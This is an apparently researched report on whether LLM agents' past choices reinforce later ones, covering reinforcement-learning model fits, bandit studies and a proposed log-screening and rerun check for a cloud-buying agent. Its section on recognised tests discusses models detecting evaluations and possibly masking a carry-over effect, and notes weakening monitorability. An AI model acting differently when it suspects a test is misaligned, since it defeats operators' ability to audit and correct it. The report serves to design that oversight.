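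Simulated choices expose the mistake because the researcher knows how they were generated. Sugawara and Katahira first simulated people who learned equally from good and bad outcomes (both learning rates were 0.5) but had a repetition bias of 1.5. Fitting a model with two learning rates and no repetition term wrongly suggested that these people learned more from good outcomes. The researchers then simulated people with learning rates of 0.5 and 0.2 and no repetition bias. Fitting a model with one learning rate and a repetition term wrongly suggested a repetition bias. Fitting a combined model, with two learning rates and a choice trace, identified the correct cause in both cases.

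They also ran a parameter recovery test, in which they simulated choices from known settings and fitted the same model to those choices to see whether it returned the original settings. The correlations between the original and fitted settings were between 0.75 and 0.98.

The combined model also changed the interpretation of real data. In an online experiment, 143 people chose between symbols that won or lost points. Without a repetition term, the fit showed more learning from good outcomes than from bad. Adding a gradual choice trace removed this difference (p = 0.59). With a repetition term that covered only the last choice, some of the difference remained (p = 0.03).

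*Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023) reanalysed nine experiments with 363 people. Adding a gradual trace reduced the apparent bias towards outcomes that confirmed a choice, but the bias remained overall and in most of the experiments.

Even the combined model can find a difference between learning rates where none exists. In *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025) fitted people's choices from ten experiments with a model that had a repetition bias and equal learning rates. They then used each person's fitted settings to simulate 1,001 new sets of choices. The combined model found a difference between the learning rates in nearly every experiment, even though the choices had been simulated with equal rates.

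A common fitting method caused part of the problem because it assumes in advance that the repetition bias is probably small. Dropping this assumption helped, but in one typical design the false difference persisted until each simulated person had made about 7,000 choices. Experiments of this kind usually collect 200 to 400 choices per person.

Vidal-Perez and colleagues therefore compared the difference found in real people with the false difference their simulations predicted. Only five of the ten experiments passed this test, but the effect across all ten was clear (p < 0.001). Biased learning and repetition bias probably both exist in people, but the fits are a poor measure of how much each contributes in any one person.

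The combined model underestimated repetition bias when that was the only cause of the extra repetition, but it did not produce a false repetition bias when biased learning was the only cause. A clearly positive w is therefore stronger evidence for self-reinforcement than a small w is against it. But causes the model leaves out, such as drifting prices, could also make w positive.

A single cloud buyer's log will rarely contain 7,000 orders. Pooling data is easier with language models than with people, because researchers can run many copies with the same weights and fit one set of learning-model parameters to all their choices. Seventy runs of 100 choices each would be enough.

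### Two planets with the same odds

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) tested a DeepSeek model, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 on a two-armed bandit, a task in which someone repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown chances of reward. All three models are now well behind the frontier. Each model played a space explorer looking for gold on planet X or planet Y. Each prompt listed every earlier trip and whether it had found gold, and the model answered with a single letter.

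In one version, both planets had gold 25 percent of the time. Each model played 200 runs of 100 trips under each of four decoding settings, which control how randomly it picks its answer. These were the results under the strictest setting, with a temperature of zero:

| Model | Runs with at least 80% of trips to one planet | Switched after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 95% | 3% |
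| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 9% |

About three quarters of trips found nothing, so a switching rate of 3 percent means only two or three switches after a failure per run. Making decoding more random changed this little. Beyond the first few trips, DeepSeek still stayed after about 85 percent of failures at a temperature of 2, the highest tested.

The models almost always visited X first, which suggests a fixed preference for the planet that came first in the instructions. But this preference can't explain their later choices, because many runs settled on Y. Gemini made 61 percent of its trips to X on average, with a standard deviation of 44 percentage points between runs, close to the largest possible for that average. So something in the record, whether the choices or their results, led runs that had started alike to settle on different planets.

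The models lost nothing by staying with one planet in this version, since both planets were equally rewarding. They also lost very little in a second version, where X had gold 75 percent of the time and Y 25 percent. Under settings that suited them, they found gold on about 73 or 74 trips out of 100, when the best possible average was 75. Wang and colleagues still call the behaviour rigid because the models rarely rechecked the other planet. The models also tended to try the better planet first, so this version didn't measure how much they would lose by settling on the worse one, as an agent might if it kept buying from a supplier whose service had declined.

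### What the fitted model leaves out

Wang and colleagues explained the behaviour with a model that learned only from rewards. It started both planets at a value of 0 and updated the value of whichever planet the explorer visited. It had no repetition term and no constant for a fixed preference. They capped b at 5.

In the version with equal odds, the estimated learning rates were low, between 0.09 and 0.22, and b was above 4.998 in every condition. The researchers conclude that the language models learn slowly and follow values almost deterministically. They say the high b is genuine and not an effect of the cap, but an estimate this close to its upper limit usually means the best-fitting value is above the limit. They also suggest adding a repetition term to test whether b is high because they fitted the wrong learning model.

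A rough check suggests that it might. The calculation is this report's own, and assumes that the fit scored a trip 1 for gold and 0 for nothing, as the study's totals do. (The paper doesn't state how the fit coded rewards.) The value of a planet that pays 25 percent of the time then hovers around 0.25, while a planet the explorer has never visited stays at 0. With b = 5, the chance of staying is

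1/(1 + exp(-5 × 0.25)) = 0.78

The language models stayed after 91 to 97 percent of failures. Even 78 percent overstates how often the fitted model would stay, because visiting the other planet tends to raise that planet's value too. Once both values are around 0.25, the fitted model chooses almost at random, so it should rarely stay on one planet for most of a run.

This objection would fail if the fit instead scored each find as 100, the number of coins in the prompt. Values would then be a hundred times larger, so with a b of 5, almost any difference in value between the planets would decide the choice.

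With rewards of 0 and 1, there are at least two ways to reach 97 percent. If the value gap stays the same, b would have to be about 14. Alternatively, b could stay at 5 if the models also had a repetition bias of about 2.2, which would mean that an agent comes to favor a planet partly because it has been there before.

Strict value-following alone could still explain a surprising amount. Consider an explorer with no repetition bias that always picks the planet with the higher value and tosses a coin if they are tied. It visits X first. Until it finds gold, both values are 0, so it keeps tossing coins. Once it finds gold on a planet, that planet's value rises above 0. Later failures shrink the value but never bring it back to 0, so the explorer never leaves.

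This explorer would settle on X in 62.5 percent of runs and switch after about 2 percent of failures. Gemini behaved similarly, making 61 percent of its trips to X and switching after 3 percent of failures. The other models match less well, since DeepSeek split its trips about evenly between the planets and GPT-4.1 switched more often. Still, one early success and a very high b could produce near-total repetition even if choosing itself had no effect. An explorer that learned from finds but almost ignored failures would get stuck similarly.

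The choices before the first find would help separate these explanations. An explorer that cares only about rewards has no reason yet to prefer the planet it has just visited, while one with a repetition bias will tend to go back. A fixed preference for X could also lead to repeat visits, but only a repetition bias should make an explorer that has moved to Y more likely to stay there. Wang and colleagues don't report these early choices separately, but they have published the data from each run, so other researchers could check.

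### A repetition bias in short games

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) includes a repetition term in its Preference-Behavior Model, which is meant to separate what an agent wants from how well it pursues it. In the model, an agent can care about the environment, its own earnings, another player's earnings and the gap between the two players' earnings. It may also plan only one step ahead, discount the future, choose at random or favour its previous action.

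The model represents this last tendency by adding a constant to the previous action's score before the softmax rule turns scores into probabilities. The constant corresponds to w in the combined rule when the trace records only the last action. It multiplies the odds of repeating that action by exp(w), so a constant of 0.5 multiplies them by about 1.65.

If the cloud buyer were otherwise indifferent between two suppliers, a bias of 0.5 would give A a 62 percent chance after an order with A and a 38 percent chance after an order with B, a carry-over effect of about 0.24. The same bias changes the probabilities less when there are more options. In the games that Abels and colleagues used, an agent chose a number from 0 to 10. If all the numbers were equally attractive, a bias of 0.5 would raise the chance of repeating the previous number from 9 to 14 percent.

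The researchers tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games where an agent's own earnings could conflict with another player's earnings or with the environment. In one game, each player decided how many tokens to put into a shared fund. The other player followed a fixed rule given in the prompt. Most agents were also told what to care about, such as equality or their own payoff.

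The researchers ran up to 1,400 games for each combination of language model, description and game. They fitted the learning model to choices in some scenarios and used it to predict choices in others. It predicted better than a version that assumed near-perfect planning, and settings fitted in one game helped to predict choices in another.

This shows that allowing for imperfect decisions improves prediction, but not that repetition bias is one of the imperfections. Abels and colleagues don't report the fitted size of the bias for any model, results from a version that removes only the bias, or a recovery test with simulated agents. The gain in prediction could have come entirely from allowing for random choices or short-sighted planning. They acknowledge that fitting preferences and decision-making together doesn't guarantee that the two can be uniquely separated.

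Separating repetition from preference would be hard for many of these agents anyway. If an agent cares only about its own earnings and the best number is the same in every round, it will repeat that number with or without a repetition bias. Only rounds in which its preferences favor a number other than its last choice provide much information about w. Some of the other players also copied the agent's previous move, which can give the agent a strategic reason to repeat or change it. If the model misjudges how the agent plans, that error may bias the repetition term.

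The games lasted one to five rounds, so each had at most four choices that could show repetition, and one-round games had none. With so many games, this is enough to detect a tendency to repeat the last action, but not a preference that builds up over forty purchases. A term for the last action alone can also miss the influence of earlier ones, as it did in the online experiment with symbols. The prompts carried forward each round's actions and results but not the agent's explanations, so the games could not reveal any tendency to stick to earlier reasoning.

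Better predictions can't show which cause produced the choices. In *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, Xie (2026) simulated people choosing repeatedly among four options whose payouts drifted over time. In one condition, their choices depended only on past rewards and random noise. Xie then trained a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to predict the choices without seeing the rewards. It gave the actual choices a typical probability of 62 percent, compared with 68 percent for a version that could see the rewards and 25 percent for guessing. The past choices were good predictors because they reflected the rewards behind them.

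Xie also tested the version with access to rewards on false histories that paired each simulated person's choices with someone else's rewards. The typical probability it assigned to the actual choices fell only from 68 to 56 percent. Under the rule that had generated the choices, the same swap lowered the typical probability from 70 to 9 percent. Anyone who judged from the small drop in the trained model's probabilities would have badly underestimated how much the choices depended on rewards, and might have attributed the rest to habit.

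## Designing a consistency check for a deployed agent

Nobody appears to have published a decision consistency score for a deployed agent, though some existing measures of other things have similar names. *LUMOS* (2026), for example, defines "decisional consistency" as the share of 11 answers to a multiple-choice question that match the most common one. The model gives each answer separately, so no answer can influence the next.

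Operators can already check agents for repetition and reliability. These checks would miss an agent that buys cloud services and is slowly locking into one supplier, but they are a useful starting point for designing a better check.

### What operators can measure now

The simplest tools detect exact repeats. OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, has a detector that is on by default and can stop an agent that seems stuck. Four identical actions with identical results trigger it, as do three identical actions that end in errors. It also catches agents that keep alternating between two actions. The detector ignores superficial differences such as timestamps and checks only events since the user's last message.

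Action loops occur in realistic conditions. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran agents with email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own virtual machines, while twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. The failures included action loops and uncontrolled use of resources.

But the cloud buyer's forty orders wouldn't trigger the OpenHands rule if a new user message started each one, or if each order returned a different confirmation. OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many models, lets developers decide which calls its loop detector treats as the same. If a developer made it treat every order with supplier A as the same call, it would detect the run of orders but couldn't identify the cause.

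Reliability measures mostly compare separate runs. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) uses the share of runs that give the most common answer, so if seven runs out of ten choose A, the score is 0.7. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) includes a stricter measure, the share of tasks that succeed in every run. Because each run starts from scratch, a buying agent that begins indifferent and later settles on one option would look undecided.

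*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an index for agent drift, a gradual change in behaviour. Four of its twelve dimensions concern consistency, such as whether the agent still uses its tools in the same order. An index like this can show that an agent has changed, but not whether the agent's own choices caused the change.

To measure persistence within a run, Lorè and colleagues used the switch rate, S, which is the share of rounds in which an agent changes its action. If the agent chooses A with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between successive choices, then over a stable period

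S = 2p(1 - p)(1 - ρ)

If the cloud buyer places 90 percent of its orders with A and each order is independent, it switches 18 percent of the time. A switch rate of 6 percent would give a ρ of about 0.67, meaning the orders come in streaks. Drifting prices could produce the same streaks. Other influences can also have large effects on persistence. Average switching fell from 63.8 to 18.9 percent when Lorè and colleagues let their small models exchange one-sentence messages before each move.

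*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tested a situation closer to the cloud buyer's. Four models arranged meetings using three groups of interchangeable tools. Only one group worked at a time, and the working group changed without warning during a 90-turn session. Ye saved each session at two points and continued it in several ways, including one in which nothing changed.

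After the first of these points, GPT-5.5 completed its task on 98 percent of turns when nothing changed and on 87 percent when the working tool group switched to one that had never worked before. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed its task on 80 and 39 percent of turns, respectively. Gemini was also much more rigid, using the same combination of tool groups throughout 66 percent of the periods Ye examined, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5.5.

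The broken tools returned failure messages, so this is a good test of whether agents respond to failure. It doesn't show that using a tool made an agent favour it. As Ye points out, some agents that missed the working group had never settled on the previous group.

### Stage one: screening the logs

In the check proposed here, the operator first screens logs for decisions that might be reinforcing themselves, then reruns those decisions with altered records. Nobody has tested this procedure, and the cloud buyer's figures are invented.

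The screen needs decisions that recur often and have nearly equal options. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) studies an extreme case, in which a model has to give a number between 1 and 30. Every number is a correct answer, so correctness can't explain why the model favours one. For the cloud buyer, the nearest equivalent is an order that A or B could fill equally well at about the same price. To find such orders, the operator can give each request to copies of the agent with empty records and keep the requests for which perhaps 30 to 70 percent of the copies choose A.

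The suppliers should appear in a new random order each time. Otherwise, a buyer that always takes the first supplier will look loyal to that supplier. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) checks 30 models for this problem. The paper treats a choice as a response to the presentation, rather than a preference, if the choice flips when the options are reordered or relabeled.

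The descriptions of the suppliers should stay the same, because wording can affect how widely an agent spreads its choices. In one of Ye's tests, GPT-5.5 had five groups of cloud storage tools. It used all five on every turn when they were described as parts of one service, but only 1.15 on average when they were described as rival providers.

For each live order, the operator sends the same request, prices and shuffled list to a fresh copy of the agent, which has an empty record and can't place real orders. This produces two series of choices, but earlier choices can influence later ones only in the live agent's series.

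Suppose the live agent's consistency rises from 0.53 in its first twenty orders to 0.79 in its last twenty, while the fresh copies' consistency rises from 0.53 to 0.54. The live agent's rise is 0.25 larger. If a price cut or a new version of the model had caused it, the copies' consistency should have risen by a similar amount.

One log of forty orders is too short for this comparison, because chance alone would move the difference by about 0.22. Averaging the difference over 25 such decisions would reduce this to about 0.045. The operator should average the differences rather than pool the orders, since pooling would mix decisions with different baselines.

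The operator should also compare overall consistency levels, because measuring only the change over time would miss an agent that settles into fixed choices early. A live agent's score of 0.95 would justify a closer look if the fresh copies scored 0.50, even if neither score changed over time.

The live agent may still have a good reason to stay with A. Its record contains delivery results and other facts about the company that the fresh copies don't have, so the screen can't establish why the agent stays with A.

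### Stage two: rerunning with altered records

For each flagged decision, the operator restores the saved state from just before the order and reruns the decision with three different records. In the first, the agent placed all its earlier orders with A, and in the second, with B. The third is neutral and hides the suppliers' names but keeps the dates, amounts and products, so the agent still knows what the company has already bought.

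The operator has to change the names everywhere they appear, including in the agent's own files. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied had files for long-term memories, daily logs and operating instructions, and could edit all of them. If the order list shows B but an old note still recommends A, the test no longer compares two clean records.

If a record shows forty punctual deliveries from one supplier, A or B, and contains no evidence about the other, an agent that learns only from outcomes could reasonably prefer the supplier in its record. The results would look exactly like self-reinforcement. To prevent this, every record should include the same delivery report, with equal evidence about both suppliers, so that only the agent's own choices differ.

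The table shows the kinds of result an operator might see, as the percentage of reruns that order from A:

| Likely cause | Record of A | Record of B | Names hidden | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed preference for A | 90 | 90 | 90 | Copies with empty records also choose A 90% of the time |
| Reward learning | 50 | 50 | 50 | All three rates fall if the delivery report favours B |
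| Less random choices | 75 | 75 | 75 | Copies with empty records choose A only 60% of the time |
| Forgetting | No order | No order | No order | The agent orders again if the latest order is missing from its record |
| Self-reinforcement | 75 | 25 | 50 | The gap widens as the number of recorded orders grows |

The forgetting pattern applies when the flagged orders were duplicates. In the loop experiments by Chen and colleagues, agents were much less likely to repeat a call when they could see that they had just made it.

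Real results will often show both a fixed preference and a carry-over effect. For example, if the agent chose A in 95 percent of reruns with a record of A, 70 percent with a record of B and 85 percent with the names hidden, it would have a fixed preference for A and a carry-over effect of 0.25.

If the results suggest self-reinforcement, the operator should also repeat the test with the same orders attributed to another agent. In the latitude experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, an earlier answer lost its influence when it was attributed to another model. If the cloud buyer still follows the record, it is treating any past order as a precedent, regardless of who placed it, and an accidental first choice could still become permanent.

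A carry-over effect doesn't necessarily lead to lock-in, because a small lead may fade. To test this, the operator can show the agent a record in which 24 of the 40 orders, or 60 percent, went to A. A's share of the record will tend to grow if the agent then chooses A in more than 60 percent of reruns, and shrink if it chooses A less often. The operator should repeat the test with 24 orders from B, because a fixed preference for A could also push the first result above 60 percent. About 180 reruns would be enough to distinguish a rate of 70 percent from one of 60 percent.

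An operator who reruns only single decisions also can't see how a whole series of orders would develop. Lorè and colleagues used both approaches, replaying fixed histories in some experiments and rerunning entire games in another. An operator could similarly start many copies of the agent with empty records and run each through forty simulated orders. If reinforcement is strong enough to cause lock-in, some copies should settle on A and others on B.

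### How many reruns the test needs

Suppose the agent chooses A in 60 percent of reruns with a record of A and in 50 percent with a record of B. For an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the 5 percent significance level, the number of reruns needed with each record is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5)/(0.6 - 0.5)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. Large effects take far fewer reruns to detect. About 36 reruns per record would distinguish 80 percent from 50 percent, while distinguishing 55 percent from 50 percent would take about 1,560.

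The formula assumes that the reruns are independent. An agent may give almost the same answer every time it reads the same text, so 385 reruns could contain little more information than one. The operator should therefore spread the reruns over many saved moments, with different requests and differently shuffled lists, and use the same moments for each record.

The analysis should also keep reruns from the same moment together. Catal and colleagues did this with their coding agents by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole projects to estimate the uncertainty in their results, because files from the same project are not independent evidence.

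False alarms become a problem when an operator tests many decisions. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of decision, of which 20 are self-reinforcing, with the ten-point difference above, and the other 980 have no carry-over effect. The test will flag about 16 of the 20 and, at the 5 percent level, about 49 of the 980, so about three quarters of the flags will be false.

In about half of the false alarms, a record of choosing A will appear to make the agent less likely to choose A. The operator can set these aside, which leaves about 25 false alarms and 16 real cases. Retesting these 41 decisions with new reruns would leave about 13 real cases and, on average, less than one false alarm.

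Catal and colleagues instead used a statistical correction that limits the expected share of false findings among all findings. With 385 reruns per record, a 5 percent limit would detect only three or four of the 20 real cases, by this report's rough estimate. Finding 16 of them would take about 860 reruns per record, so retesting takes fewer reruns here.

Even so, the first round would take 770,000 reruns for the records of A and B alone, which is the main reason to screen the logs first. If the screen reduced the 1,000 decisions to 100 and kept 15 of the 20 real cases, the first round would take 77,000 reruns and flag about 12 real cases and four others.

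### When persistence is sensible

An agent may have good reasons to repeat the choice in its record. Staying with supplier A could save the company from negotiating another contract and training staff on another system. The operator can remove these reasons by stating in every rerun that the company already uses both suppliers and that switching costs nothing.

The operator can also measure how much the persistence costs by lowering B's price until the reruns split evenly between A and B. Suppose the split is even at equal prices when the names are hidden, but B must be 6 percent cheaper to get an even split when the record shows orders from A. The company could then be paying up to 6 percent too much because of its past orders. An operator would probably find this figure more useful than a carry-over effect.

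Adjusting prices also helps with agents that almost always make the same choice. If fresh copies choose A 98 percent of the time, their expected consistency is already 0.96, so it can hardly rise. The operator can lower B's price until the copies split more evenly, then run the test at those prices. Making the model's output more random would also create variation, but the tested agent would then behave differently from the deployed one.

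Many operators want their agents to be more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues argue that erratic approvals damage users' trust and that varying sequences of actions make audits harder. They suggest that companies could require a minimum level of consistency before moving an agent from a trial into production.

The proposed check is compatible with this advice because it doesn't treat repetition as a fault. A company that wants to use one supplier can say so in the instructions, which gives every copy of the agent the same reason to choose that supplier. Self-reinforcement, by contrast, can make copies less consistent with one another. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that an agent can be consistent while pursuing goals its user didn't intend.

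### Model updates and recognised tests

An operator can't assume that a new version of a model will start with the same preferences as the old one. *When Every Choice Is Correct* cites comparisons of models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches them to follow requests. The tuning changed how often the models chose each number, but it didn't lead different models to share a favourite.

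Every log entry should include the model's version, and the operator should start a new series of scores whenever the version changes. Running the saved moments through the new version will show whether the carry-over effect is still there. The operator should test flagged decisions quickly, because the developer may withdraw the old version, and the original decisions can't be rerun without it.

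Models may also recognise a rerun as a test and behave differently. The blogger cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts, an analysis of the model's internal activity connected its awareness of being tested to a specific choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Routine purchases may look much less like tests than audit scenarios do.

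Ye searched the models' written reasoning for references to a benchmark, test or experiment, and found none in 35,095 pieces of reasoning from DeepSeek V4 Pro and 37 in 44,240 from Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5. This is encouraging, but a word search can't detect suspicions that a model doesn't write down. Written reasoning may also become less useful for this purpose. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its pre-deployment tests suggest several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

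The operator can make reruns more realistic by starting from real sessions, changing only the suppliers' names and intercepting the final order before it reaches anyone. The operator can also rerun some decisions with their original records. If the agent chooses A 80 percent of the time in live use but only 55 percent in these reruns, something about the test is affecting its choices.

An agent that suspects it is being tested might try to look impartial by choosing between A and B more evenly, whatever its record shows. This would hide a carry-over effect, so a negative result is less informative if the agent may have recognised the test. A large positive result is harder to explain by such suspicion, because the agent's response to the suspected test would have to depend on which supplier was in its record.

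### Acting on a confirmed finding

A confirmed finding would justify changing what the agent reads before that kind of decision. For example, the software could hide the suppliers' names in past orders, or a fresh copy of the agent could compare the quotes while the main agent handles the rest of the purchase. The operator should then repeat the reruns to check that the effect has gone and that the agent hasn't started placing duplicate orders.

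New instructions take less effort but are less dependable. Ye told agents to reuse the tool that had most recently worked and to switch groups after a failure. Ye's main score is the product of the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. With the new instructions, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74, while MiMo's and Gemini's barely changed. The same instructions could make things worse for the cloud buyer, because if both suppliers always deliver, an agent that reuses whatever worked last will always stay with its first choice.

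Listing the alternatives may not help either. Catal and colleagues measured how much more often models chose their own developer's services than unaffiliated models did. When the prompt included documentation for several providers, this gap fell from 51.0 to 10.6 percentage points for Amazon's Nova Pro, but rose from 13.1 to 19.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The operator would also have reason to review past orders and compare what the company paid with what the fresh copies' choices would have cost. If the difference is negligible, hiding the names may be enough for this decision. Replacing or retraining the model would be hard to justify unless the same effect appeared in several costly decisions and changing the record didn't remove it.
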